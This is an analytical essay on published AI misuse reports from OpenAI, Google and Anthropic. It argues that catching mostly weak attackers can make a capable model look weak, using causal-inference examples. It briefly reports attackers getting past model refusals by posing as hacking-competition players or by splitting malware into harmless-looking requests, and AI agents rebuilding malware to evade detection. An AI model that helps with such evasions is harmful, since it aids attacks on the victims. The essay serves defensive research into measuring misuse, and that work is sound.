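# Weak attackers or weak models: what detected AI misuse shows about uplift

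## What did the misuse reports of 2024 and 2025 say, and what has been inferred from them?

In an AI misuse report, a provider (a company that runs an AI model for others to use) describes malicious users it has found and banned. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began publishing these reports in February 2024. Google and Anthropic, which run the Gemini and Claude models, have since published their own. The banned users include hackers who work for governments, scam networks, malware writers and covert influence operations, which push political messages through fake accounts and hide who is behind them. Security companies call all of these users threat actors.

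People outside the AI companies cannot read the chats, so arguments about uplift rely heavily on these reports. Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with AI and what the same actor would have achieved without it. Through 2024 and most of 2025, the companies kept reaching much the same conclusion, that attackers were using AI to do familiar things somewhat faster. Many readers took this as a finding about what AI can do. The companies had mostly claimed less than that, and the way cases reach publication is a reason for some caution about drawing that conclusion.

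### How a case gets into a report

Every case starts with a lead, which can come from a provider's own monitoring. Single prompts rarely reveal much, because a request to translate a text or repair some code looks the same whoever sends it. OpenAI calls this the "gray zone" in its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, and its investigators therefore look for patterns of behaviour rather than individual exchanges.

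Many leads come from outside the AI company. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) explains that, for the first round of cases, the company's analysts collected activity from infrastructure they already tied to known groups and passed it to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024), a source told the company in May 2024 that a suspected Chinese group, SweetSpecter, was emailing malware to OpenAI employees. OpenAI's staff examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that used it too. A second tip led to CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group, and a Microsoft publication about an influence operation's web domains led to more accounts.

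Investigators then review the accounts' requests and the model's responses, and compare them with what other security firms have published. In one case from October 2025, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which are deceptive emails meant to steal passwords or plant malware. The company closes the accounts and, where it sees fit, shares technical traces with partners.

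Finally, companies choose which cases to publish. OpenAI described its October 2024 cases as a "sample" that illustrated the variety of what it had disrupted. Microsoft was following more than 300 threat actors and profiled five, picking the activity it thought best represented the techniques defenders would need to track. These choices are sensible for warning defenders, but they don't produce a sample suited to estimating what attackers in general gain from AI.

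The provider also sees only part of each attack. According to OpenAI, threat actors mostly used its models in a middle phase, after acquiring basics such as email addresses and social media accounts but before releasing finished malware or posts. The provider often has to guess what happened next. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) described people who were using ChatGPT to win remote jobs under false identities, but acknowledged that the company could not independently assess whether the schemes had worked.

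### The verdicts, from February 2024 to February 2026

The earliest assessment is now mainly of historical interest, but it influenced later ones. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had cut off five state-affiliated groups: two Chinese, one Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian. The groups had looked up public information, translated documents, searched for coding errors and run basic coding tasks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) concludes that the company's models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". Microsoft added that the two companies had not yet seen "particularly novel or unique" attack techniques resulting from AI use.

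OpenAI reported similar findings later that year. In May 2024 it wrote in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that such operations had not significantly increased their audiences through its services. In October it reported that it had disrupted more than 20 operations since the start of the year and had seen no evidence of "meaningful breakthroughs" in making new malware or building viral audiences. The deception in that report with the greatest reach on social media was a hoax about the use of AI.

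Google reached a similar view of Gemini in January 2025. Its team wrote that AI was a useful tool for threat actors but "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be", as quoted by Computer Weekly. TechTarget reported that Google had found some productivity gains but no novel capabilities. According to TechTarget, Google also claimed that Gemini's safety measures triggered whenever threat actors attempted explicitly malicious tasks.

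OpenAI's June 2025 report contains ten cases, and its executive summary contains no overall assessment of uplift. The cases were often unimpressive. A marketing firm in the Philippines used ChatGPT to produce thousands of political comments for TikTok and Facebook, but none of the comments OpenAI found had more than single-digit replies, likes or shares.

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025), the web announcement of OpenAI's October 2025 report, contains the sentence that people quote most readily, which says that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability". By then OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that across every case it had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new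 capabilities". His colleague Ben Nimmo stood by an assessment from a year earlier, which gave LEX 18's *'Evolution, not revolution'* its headline, and added that evolution moves fast in AI.

A month later, however, Google announced in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) that attackers were no longer using AI just for productivity and had begun to deploy new kinds of AI-enabled malware in live operations. Google listed five malware families with novel AI features, three of which it had observed in operations. One of the three, PROMPTSTEAL, asks a language model for Windows commands from the infected machine and runs them there to gather the victim's documents. A Russian state group had used it against Ukraine. Another family, PROMPTFLUX, asks Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus software will not recognise it, but Google found it unfinished and unable to compromise a network. The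 shift was therefore real but still at an early stage. Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, contrasted it with the January analysis, in which threat actors had used Gemini "mostly for productivity gains".

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that the company had "not yet observed" government-backed groups or influence operations "achieving breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". That statement does not cover ordinary criminals, whom Google discusses elsewhere in the report. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a transition to "industrial-scale" use of generative models by adversaries.

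### From the cases to a claim about AI

People who cite these verdicts as evidence that AI gives attackers little help rarely set out the steps. The argument needs something like this:

1. The misuse that providers have detected is modest.
2. Detected misuse resembles misuse as a whole.
3. What misusers achieve with a model shows what the model can do for an attacker.
4. So the uplift from AI models is low.

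The reports give premise 1 most of its support. The joint statement of February 2024, OpenAI's reports of October 2024 and October 2025, and Google's of January 2025 and February 2026 all describe cases and conclude that little new had come of them. OpenAI's May 2024 finding on audiences supports the premise for influence operations, and its June 2025 report adds weak cases but no general judgement. Google's November 2025 report is evidence against the premise, at least for malware.

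The word "modest" could mislead, though, because the companies mostly asked whether attackers had done something new or, for influence operations, whether they had found an audience. A scam network that sends ten times as many messages by an old method has gained something, but a search for new techniques would miss it.

None of the reports argues that detected misuse resembles misuse as a whole, and several contain reasons to doubt it. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2024 that it would not be able to stop every instance. In June 2025 it described itself as "only one part of the world of AI", and its October 2025 report covers attackers who appeared to be using several companies' models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) repeats the point about moving between models. Google's more alarming finding came partly from looking beyond Gemini accounts. The PROMPTSTEAL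 malware queried Qwen, a model that Google does not run, through the hosting site Hugging Face, so Google could not have found it by monitoring Gemini accounts.

One observation slightly favours the premise. The fake job applicants of June 2025 had probably built AI into every step of their work, and OpenAI remarked that this "increased their exposure". If heavy users are easier to spot, the detected cases should lean towards the people who rely on AI most, and large gains should show up among them. But people who rely heavily on a model don't necessarily use it well, and the remark concerns only one set of schemes.

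OpenAI did offer evidence about what its models could do, but it came from tests rather than the misuse cases. In February 2024 it said the five groups' activities were consistent with earlier red-team assessments, in which it had worked with outside security experts to probe GPT-4 for dangerous uses. Those assessments had found that GPT-4 offered little help with cyberattacks beyond what public tools without AI already provided. In October 2024 OpenAI also cited its assessment of GPT-4o under its Preparedness Framework, the policy by which it judges dangerous capabilities. If these tests were sound, they directly support low uplift for those two models, without premises 2 and 3, but they don't cover later models. OpenAI's executive summary of October 2025 cites the cases but no test of this kind, so readers need premise 3 to infer the model's limits from them. They also need it to infer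 limits from Google's verdicts of January 2025 and February 2026, which concern what threat actors had managed to do.

Refusals widen that gap. A Russian-speaking malware developer in the October 2025 report could not get malicious code from ChatGPT by asking for it, so the developer requested harmless-looking components and, OpenAI believes, assembled them elsewhere. The code this person obtained reflects the model's safeguards as well as its ability. Google described a user whom Gemini first refused and then helped after the user claimed to be playing in a hacking competition, which means Gemini was already able to help when it refused.

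### Who drew the wider conclusion

The providers mostly limit their claims to their own evidence. They write about "our models", the cases they disrupted, and what their staff have "not yet observed". But some of their claims are broader. After his remark about efficiency gains, Flossman added that AI can help bad actors "at the margins", which is a claim about AI in general. Google's "game-changer" sentence of January 2025 is also about AI in general, although its evidence came from Gemini. Google cited the agreement of its industry peers as support, but those peers were mostly looking at their own banned users too, so their agreement adds less than it seems to.

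Journalists at three outlets went further, drawing conclusions about generative AI as a whole from the users whom one or two companies had caught. That inference depends on premise 2. On the day of the first joint statement, Virtualization Review (2024) concluded from it that generative AI "for now seems to be just another tool in the bad guys' arsenal". After OpenAI's October 2024 report, CyberScoop judged that the technology's "overall impact" complemented existing methods and was not a game changer. Analytics India Magazine's *AI is Not a Game Changer for Threat Actors Yet, Says Google* said that AI was "not yet a significant asset for threat actors", a stronger claim than Google's, since Google had called it useful. The first two outlets hedged with "for now seems" and "appears".

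The same material can also suggest the opposite. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the February 2024 cases "very tangible evidence" of misuse risks that people in AI safety had long predicted. The cases do show that state-affiliated groups tried to use the models for things like phishing, but they don't show how much the groups gained.

### Two explanations for modest misuse

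Suppose premise 1 is true and detected misuse really was modest through most of this period. Two explanations compete to account for it.

The **model-limited explanation** is that the models could not have helped anyone much more. On this view, even a far more capable attacker with the same access would have saved some time and gained little else.

The **actor-limited explanation** is that the people who got caught could not get more out of the models. A more capable attacker might have gained a great deal from the same models, and the published cases would not show it.

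A single case often fits both explanations. In October 2025 OpenAI described a group of Chinese-language users who used ChatGPT to help write phishing emails and work on malware. They discussed the details of AES, a standard encryption method, for hiding the traffic between their malware and its controllers, but then protected that traffic with a simple fixed key. OpenAI judged their work consistent with a "technically competent but unsophisticated actor" and found that its model had given them no new offensive capability. ChatGPT may have had nothing better to offer, or a better engineer might have gotten much more from the same conversation.

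## What would show that AI gave an attacker uplift?

OpenAI could read what its group of phishing and malware writers asked ChatGPT to do. It could not watch the same people attempt the same work without ChatGPT. A claim about uplift needs both, since it rests on a subtraction:

Uplift = Y(with AI) − Y(without AI)

Y is the outcome of interest, such as the number of firms an attacker breaches in a year. Y(with AI) is what the attacker achieved using AI. Y(without AI) is the baseline: what the same attacker would have achieved with every other resource still available, including search engines, leaked hacking tools and hired programmers. Statisticians call this baseline a counterfactual outcome. Nobody can observe it once the attacker has used AI, so a case report contains only Y(with AI).

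People who study misuse define uplift in much this way, but they choose different baselines. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes it as the margin between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model supplies, and adds that "confident nonsense carries no uplift". That baseline suits a request for information, but it is too low for a criminal who can also buy tools or pay for help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate the harm from nine kinds of attack with little or no AI, then estimates what AI would add. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI".

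### Two attackers and 20 firms each

Suppose two attackers use the same model for a year. One has ten years of hacking experience and the other is a beginner. Each steals passwords by phishing, copies customer databases and breaches 20 firms before the provider bans them.

| Attacker | Firms breached with AI | Firms breached without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Beginner | 20 | 0 | 20 |

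The two case reports would list the same number of victims, the same old methods, and similar chats in which the model drafts emails and repairs scripts. The attackers differ only in the third column, which the provider cannot see. If an attacker commits twenty breaches with AI, the uplift could be anywhere from 0 to 20, or even negative if the model's bad advice wasted the attacker's time.

Chat logs record exactly what the model did, but not how much difference it made. The model may have written every one of the veteran's scripts, even though the veteran would have written or bought most of them anyway.

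The size of the uplift also depends on which outcome Y measures. Suppose the veteran would have needed ten months of work for 18 breaches without AI, but made 20 with AI in two months. The uplift is small if Y counts breaches, but if Y measures working time, it is eight months, which the veteran can spend on more victims next year.

Murray and colleagues separate three kinds of uplift. Volume uplift means an actor can launch more attacks, efficacy uplift means each attack is more likely to succeed, and target uplift means the actor can go after larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. If an attacker makes 100 attempts a year and 2% succeed, the result is two breaches. Ten times as many attempts at the same success rate would give 20 breaches, and so would the same 100 attempts at a 20% success rate. Neither change requires a technique that is new to defenders. In the nine scenarios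 that Murray and colleagues modelled, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the added risk, and no single factor accounted for most of it. The risk estimates came from the judgements of experts and of language models playing experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

"Without AI" also has to be defined. A provider may reasonably ask what its own model added, but an attacker who loses one model can often switch to another. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform for researchers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. For users like these, the uplift from Claude alone could be close to zero even if the uplift from AI were large. Measuring the uplift from AI in general requires a baseline that excludes every model.

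In a trial, researchers can estimate what people achieve with and without a model by comparing people who have one with similar people who don't, as in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Investigators of a real attack have to infer what the attacker would have achieved without the model. Many readers of their reports have relied on other features of the case instead.

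### Novelty of technique

The commonest substitute is novelty, the test behind most of the company verdicts of 2024 and 2025.

Anthropic's September 2026 report shows how much that test can miss. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. For speed, it cites breaches that took two to three hours, and for scale, individual operators who handled dozens of victims in parallel. Anthropic doesn't define depth separately, but the word seems to cover both how far attackers get into a victim's systems and how much specialist knowledge they can draw on.

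Anthropic claims that AI has given attackers large gains. It writes that a lone political hacker, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Yet it also writes that none of the cyber operations depended on "some entirely novel technique". The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Judged by novelty, these cases would be mundane, and many would fit OpenAI's October 2025 description of bolting AI onto old playbooks "to move faster". OpenAI offered that description as a limit on what attackers had gained, but Anthropic counts moving faster as a form of uplift. The two companies could therefore agree on every fact about an attacker and publish conclusions that sound opposed.

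"Entirely novel" is also a strict standard. Anthropic credits one attacker with exploiting a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and one group with finding unknown vulnerabilities in a security product. A new flaw of a familiar type evidently doesn't count as a new technique, so whether an attack counts as novel depends on how narrowly the analyst defines a technique.

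None of this makes Anthropic's estimate of the baseline reliable. When the company writes that a campaign would once have needed a team, it is estimating Y(without AI), but its investigators saw the attackers only while they were using Claude. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". The report is good evidence that attackers can save a great deal of labour while using old techniques, but weaker evidence of how much any one of them gained.

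In a case involving bird flu research, Anthropic judged that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical, partly because the researcher had used only older, weaker models that could not do expert-level biology. A model cannot supply an ability it lacks, so testing the model can set an upper limit on uplift even when we don't know what the actor could have done without it.

A new technique can also make uplift look greater than it is. The developer of PROMPTFLUX, self-rewriting malware that Google found in 2025, had gained a new technique, but the malware was unfinished and had no victims yet.

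Novelty is still worth tracking. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, include it among the factors that determine how much harm AI misuse could do, because new kinds of attack may get past existing defences. They rate AI-written phishing emails as less worrying partly because people could already write such emails. They also consider who is adopting the tool and whether it lets less skilled people attack, and they treat lower costs and larger scale as reasons attackers would adopt it. An analyst who tests only for novelty measures whether defenders need new defences, which is useful, but does not measure uplift.

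### Severity of harm and amount of use

The severity of the harm is also a poor guide to uplift. A state intelligence service might use AI to steal a ministry's entire archive when it could have stolen nearly all of it without AI. A beginner's first break-in might cost one shop a few hundred pounds but have been impossible without AI. The espionage is far more serious, but the beginner gained more uplift, at least as a share of what each achieved. Anthropic similarly describes harm and autonomy, the degree to which AI carries out an attack without human direction, as "separate axes". Several of the worst compromises in its report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

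Risk scores that combine severity with other signals have the same limitation. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. An account could receive up to 35 points for the threat the actor posed, 35 for the model's capacity to help and the interface used, and 30 for actual or potential impact. The researchers add the points rather than multiplying them so that a case with one element missing still registers. For example, an inexperienced user with no harmful intent might stumble into making a working exploit that can spread by itself. The researchers want this case to stand out because the model has provided "substantial uplift".

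That is a sensible way to decide which cases deserve attention, and Guru and colleagues describe the scores as measures of concern, not predictions of success. But the score doesn't subtract a baseline. It adds points for the actor's technical sophistication, so if the veteran and the beginner matched on everything else, the veteran would score higher, even though the beginner gained ten times as much. The researchers remove sophistication from the score, find that it correlates only weakly with what remains (r = 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match), and conclude that an actor's skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a model might provide. But the correlation shows only that skill is loosely related to the other grounds for concern, not how skill relates to uplift.

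Heavy use of AI is weak evidence that an attacker gained much from it, though people often treat it as a sign of uplift, probably because providers can easily see it. Anthropic found one Russian-speaking espionage actor using AI at every stage of its operations, but it also considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that was breaking into government networks long before these models existed. A stuck beginner, meanwhile, might need only a single answer to get past the one step that had defeated them. By July 2026, a Paris Peace Forum white paper (2026) was arguing that policymakers could, for most purposes, take attackers' use of AI for granted, and that the more consequential gap was in evidence on actual misuse.

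The volume of AI output matters when it replaces labour the actor could not have found elsewhere. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks for a network of fake dating apps, and the uplift depends on how many human writers the operators could have afforded to hire. Even a vast number of messages may add little if the operation was never limited by how much it could write. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suspect that this is true of phishing, where the attacker also needs infrastructure and expertise.

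### When AI has already improved the evidence of skill

Investigators could at least estimate the baseline if they knew each actor's sophistication, meaning the skill, resources and organisation the actor has apart from AI. But they often judge sophistication from the quality of the operation, which AI has already improved.

"Sophisticated" was a vague label for cyberattacks even before chatbots. Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations* lists intrusions that companies and journalists had described this way, from break-ins at film studios to attacks on the Pentagon. The Cipher Brief's *Mitigating “The Legend of Sophistication” in Cyber Operations* gives some reasons why the label is used so widely. Victims may get a larger insurance payout if the intruder sounds formidable, security companies compete for attention, and outside observers often lack the forensic data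 to check. Guitton and Korzak's *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* (2013) warned that the sophistication of an attack may not be enough to determine where it came from.

AI can hide its own uplift by making an attacker look more skilled. Suppose a beginner who could breach no firms alone breaches 20 with AI. An investigator who sees the clean code may assume that the attacker was skilled enough to breach all 20 unaided. That sets the baseline at 20, so the estimated uplift is zero when the true figure is 20. The more the model helped, the more skilled the beginner appears, and the less of the result the investigator attributes to AI.

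The same mistake can distort comparisons between groups. In a hypothetical group of ten beginners, none could breach a firm without AI. With AI, four breach 20 firms each and six breach one each, so the average uplift is 8.6 breaches. An investigator who judges skill by results will classify the four as skilled and the other six as unskilled. Because this removes the beginners AI helped most from the supposedly unskilled group, that group's average is only one breach, and a reader will conclude that AI does little for beginners.

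Anthropic's own data may contain some of this error. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude graded each actor's technical sophistication from the actor's prompts and use of tools. The grade covered the operator's skill as well as the expertise the work required, the depth of the capabilities, and whether the tools were custom-built or off the shelf. If Claude built a custom tool, the tool shows much less about what the operator understands than the prompts can.

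This makes one of the study's most striking results hard to interpret. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors used about 16 distinct attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues note that five years earlier, 16 techniques might have signalled a well-resourced, mature operation. Anthropic may be right that AI has given unskilled attackers a range that only experts used to have. But if some actors graded as skilled were beginners with good help, the two groups would look similar partly because the grading had mixed them. The study also counts techniques that actors asked the model to help with, so it doesn't show how many they could have managed alone.

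Anthropic's September report acknowledges that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". If that is right, sophistication has also become a poor signal of the operator's own skill, for the same reason.

Investigators can also overestimate uplift by underestimating the attacker's skill. Skilled people often ask simple questions, and some do so on purpose. One Iranian actor in Anthropic's report broke malware projects into harmless-looking web-development requests. An analyst who mistook such prompts for a novice's would credit AI with abilities the attacker already had.

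### Traces of the attacker's own skill

The most useful evidence of an attacker's baseline skill is probably what they did before capable models were available, because AI has had less chance to affect it. A group with a long record of successful intrusions was already skilled, whatever it now asks a chatbot to do. The baseline of someone with no record is harder to judge, because they may have used another name or never been caught.

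Education and work history help for the same reason. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as computing undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a security company. That suggests some training and limited professional experience, but it doesn't settle what they could do, since some students are very good hackers. Language can be a clearer case. An operator who knows no Arabic could not have held conversations in a Syrian dialect without help, so what they could have done without AI depends on whether they could have found an interpreter.

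Operational mistakes, which expose an attacker's identity or equipment, can show the limits of the attacker's own understanding. One member of a data-theft network ran a pipeline that searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, but left a server's address and the access tokens for several messaging bots exposed. This suggests that the operator may be less skilled than the tools imply. It doesn't prove it, because experts get careless too, and a model can write insecure code that the operator never checks.

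How an actor responds to failure may be more revealing. When a Yemen-based weapons group test-fired a guided rocket and the test apparently failed, its members went back to Claude within hours to find out why. They may have been unable to diagnose the fault themselves, or they may have used the quickest source of help, as engineers often do. The evidence of uplift would be stronger if they had lost access to every model and then been unable to find the fault.

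None of these traces gives an exact baseline, but an investigator can combine several to estimate a range. If the beginner's history, training and mistakes all suggest they could have breached no more than three firms unaided, then AI uplift accounts for at least 17 of those 20 breaches.

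## How can catching mostly weak attackers make a capable model look weak?

If skilled attackers gain more from a model and also get caught less often, the average uplift among caught attackers will be lower than the average among everyone who misuses the model. This is true even if an investigator can measure the uplift of every caught attacker exactly.

An attacker's skill can mislead an analyst in three ways, and confounding is only one of them. People often call the whole problem confounding because it stems from the attacker's skill.

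### Confounding, effect modification and selection by detection

Confounding happens when a third factor influences both things an analyst is comparing. Skill may influence both who uses AI and who succeeds. Imagine 100 skilled attackers who breach ten firms each and 100 beginners who breach one each, whether or not they use AI. If 80 of the skilled attackers and 20 of the beginners use it, the users average 8.2 breaches and the non-users 2.8. AI seems to add 5.4 breaches per attacker, although it made no difference to anyone. If 20 of the skilled attackers and 80 of the beginners used it instead, AI would seem to reduce breaches by the same amount. Comparing users with equally skilled non-users avoids this error.

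According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow confident attribution, because a crime trend may come from AI or from something unrelated. For misuse reports, this confounding is a smaller problem than the lack of any comparison with non-users, since everyone in the reports used AI.

Effect modification means that the size of AI's effect differs between kinds of actor, as it did for the veteran who gained two breaches and the beginner who gained 20. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect such differences, and write that the harm from misuse depends significantly on the profile of the actors who adopt the technology. Effect modification is a fact about attackers and models, not an error, and an average over a fair sample of attackers would account for it.

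Selection by detection means that researchers can study only the attackers who were caught, and that an attacker's chance of getting caught depends on skill. The cases therefore overrepresent some skill levels. This alone need not distort the average uplift, because if attackers at every skill level gain the same amount, the average is the same whichever ones the provider catches.

A capable model can look weak when attackers' skill affects both how much they gain from it and how likely the provider is to catch them. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* describes the same combination in research that uses genes to estimate causal effects, where a factor can alter both the size of an effect and who enters the sample. The sample then has a different mix of people from the population, so the average effect differs too.

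### The causal diagram

In a causal diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. A simple diagram for AI misuse has four boxes: the attacker's skill, use of AI, success, and detection. Arrows run from skill to the other three, because skilled attackers succeed more often, hide better, and may be more or less likely to use AI. The arrow from AI use to success is the effect to be measured. Arrows also run to detection from AI use, because a provider can catch only the people who use its model, and from success, because victims call in investigators.

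These diagrams have no standard symbol for effect modification. The paper on genetic studies informally uses a dotted arrow that points at another arrow. Here the dotted arrow would run from skill to the arrow between AI use and success.

Detection is what statisticians call a collider, a variable that two other variables influence (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*). An analyst who studies only caught attackers is conditioning on the collider, which means holding detection fixed at "yes". This can create a link between the causes of detection or hide an existing one. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) illustrates this effect with two coins. You can't normally infer the result of one coin toss from the other. But if you know that at least one coin landed tails, a head on the first means the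 second is a tail.

Griffith and colleagues give an example that applies well to AI misuse. Suppose that early in the pandemic, Britain offered COVID-19 tests to health workers whatever their symptoms, but to other people only if they were ill enough for hospital. Among people with test results, health workers would seem to have relatively mild disease, even if their work exposed them to more of the virus and made them sicker than average.

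Attackers who use AI are like the health workers, in that a provider can find them in its logs whether or not their attacks work. Other attackers mostly come to light after they have done some damage. Suppose 100 attackers use AI and 100 don't, and half of each group succeed, so AI makes no difference. The provider catches half of the AI users, 25 who succeeded and 25 who failed. Investigators trace half of the successful attackers who worked without AI, also 25 people, and never hear about the failures. In the combined files, 50% of the AI users succeeded and 100% of the others did, so AI appears to make attackers less successful. Even if AI had raised its users' success rate from 50% to 80%, they would still look worse than the attackers without it. Comparing the weak cases in misuse reports with the destructive attacks in the news therefore doesn't show that AI is of little use to attackers.

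Selection can change the direction of an estimate in real data too. Griffith and colleagues discuss a British symptom-tracking app whose users were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection, judged by their symptoms, if they took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug. Among only the users who had taken a test, the drugs appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that different people were selected into the two samples.

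Misuse reports can't tell us how many attackers there are, and they may also mislead us about how AI use relates to results. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argues that collider bias can distort associations in an unrepresentative sample. Researchers often assume that such a sample spoils estimates of how common something is but leaves associations more or less intact.

Using AI can also change who gets caught. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) gives the example of a workplace programme meant to reduce sick days. If the programme also persuades people with chronic illnesses to stay at the company, comparing sick days before and after mixes its effect on sick days with its effect on who stays. Something similar could happen with attackers. The Russian espionage actor in Anthropic's September 2026 report had AI agents check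 whether security products were flagging its malware, and rebuild the malware until it was no longer flagged. If AI helps some attackers avoid detection, the people it helps most may be missing from the records of detected misuse.

Mathur and Shpitser also distinguish two kinds of selection bias, following earlier work by Lu and colleagues. The first makes the estimate wrong even for the people in the sample, as with the health workers. The second leaves the estimate right for the sample but wrong for the population. The second kind alone can make a capable model look weak, as an example with invented numbers can show.

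### Two worlds with almost the same case files

Suppose 900 weak attackers and 100 strong ones misuse a model, and the provider catches 40% of the weak attackers and 2% of the strong ones. Uplift here means the number of extra firms an attacker breaches per year because of the model. In World A, every attacker breaches five extra firms. In World B, each weak attacker breaches five extra firms and each strong attacker breaches 50.

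| | Weak | Strong | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 in total |
| Misusers the provider catches | 360 | 2 | 362 in total |
| Uplift in World A | 5 | 5 | 5 on average |
| Uplift in World B | 5 | 50 | 9.5 on average |

In World A, the average uplift among caught attackers is 5.0, which is also the true average. In World B, the 360 weak attackers who were caught gained 1,800 breaches in total and the two strong ones gained 100, so the average across all 362 is about 5.2. The true average in World B is 9.5, nearly twice as high.

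The provider is right about each person it caught, and its figure of 5.2 is correct for that group. Reading their chats more closely would not bring the figure nearer to 9.5, because more than half of the uplift in World B (5,000 of 9,500 breaches) goes to the strong attackers, and 98 of those 100 people never appear in the files.

Now suppose the provider publishes 40 cases, drawn at random from the people it caught, and the attacker gained five breaches in each. OpenAI had disrupted and reported about 40 networks by October 2025, but everything else here is made up. A reader who initially gave each world a 50% chance of being real can work out how far the cases should change that view by comparing how probable the cases would be in each world.

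In World A, all 40 cases are certain to be mundane, because nobody gains more than five breaches. In World B, all 40 will be mundane if all 40 attackers are weak. Each caught attacker has a 360 in 362 chance of being weak, or about 99.4%, so the chance that all 40 are weak is about 80%. The evidence is therefore nearly as likely in World B as in World A. If the two worlds start out equally likely, the probability of World A rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.80), or about 56%.

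If the provider had caught 40% of strong attackers, as it did of weak ones, the same 40 cases would be much stronger evidence for World A. One in ten caught attackers would be strong, so all 40 cases would be mundane in World B only about 1.5% of the time. The reader's belief in World A should then rise to about 98.5%.

| Share of strong attackers the provider catches | Chance that all 40 cases are weak attackers | Belief in World A after 40 mundane cases |
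|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 2% | 80% | 56% |
| 10% | 33% | 75% |
| 40% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

The number of cases matters far less than how detection varies with skill. If the provider caught weak and strong attackers at the same rate, two mundane cases would shift the reader's belief about as much as 40 do when it catches only 2% of strong attackers. Under the unequal rates, the reader would need roughly 760 mundane cases in a row to reach 98.5% confidence. If the provider never caught a strong attacker, no number of cases would help, because the files would be identical in both worlds.

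Even the small rise from 50% to 56% depends on the reader not knowing how skilled the attackers were. It comes entirely from the chance that one of the 40 was strong and gained only five breaches, which could not happen in World B. If the report also established that all 40 were weak, the reader should go back to 50%. The provider catches people at the same rates in both worlds, so catching 40 weak attackers is equally likely in each. If a report describes its attackers as unskilled, then their results are not evidence that the model offers little to anyone.

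The example is also generous to the reports, because it assumes that investigators know every attacker's baseline.

### Can an analyst correct for the missing attackers?

Researchers in other fields regularly need to carry a result from the people they studied to people they didn't. Pearl and Bareinboim begin with a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well on people of the same age in both cities, the solution is simple. Take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles, weight it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the results. The equivalent for misuse is:

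Average uplift = (uplift of the weak × their share of misusers) + (uplift of the strong × their share of misusers)

In World B this gives 5 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1 = 9.5, the correct answer. But the analyst has to know how much strong attackers gain, and the case files contain almost no strong attackers from whom to estimate it. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) sets out the general requirement that each kind of person in the population must have at least some fixed, nonzero chance of entering the sample. World B technically meets this requirement, since a strong attacker's chance is 2%, but 40 cases will contain an average of only 0.2 strong attackers.

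An analyst who somehow knew the detection rates could try to correct for them by counting each weak attacker in the files as 2.5 people and each strong one as 50. The corrected average would still be 5 if the 40 cases included no strong attacker and about 20 if they included one, so no sample of 40 can produce the true average of 9.5.

*Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews two common responses when a sample leaves out a group entirely. One is to narrow the claim to the people the sample covers. For misuse reports, that would mean claiming low uplift only for the sort of attacker who gets caught, which is defensible but no longer answers the question about the model. The other is to leave the factor that separates the missing group out of the analysis. Leaving out skill would be fine if it made little difference to uplift, but people disagree about whether it does. The paper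 proposes combining the sample with a simulation model, which brings in knowledge from outside the sample. For AI misuse, that knowledge could come from trials or from tests of what a model can do in expert hands.

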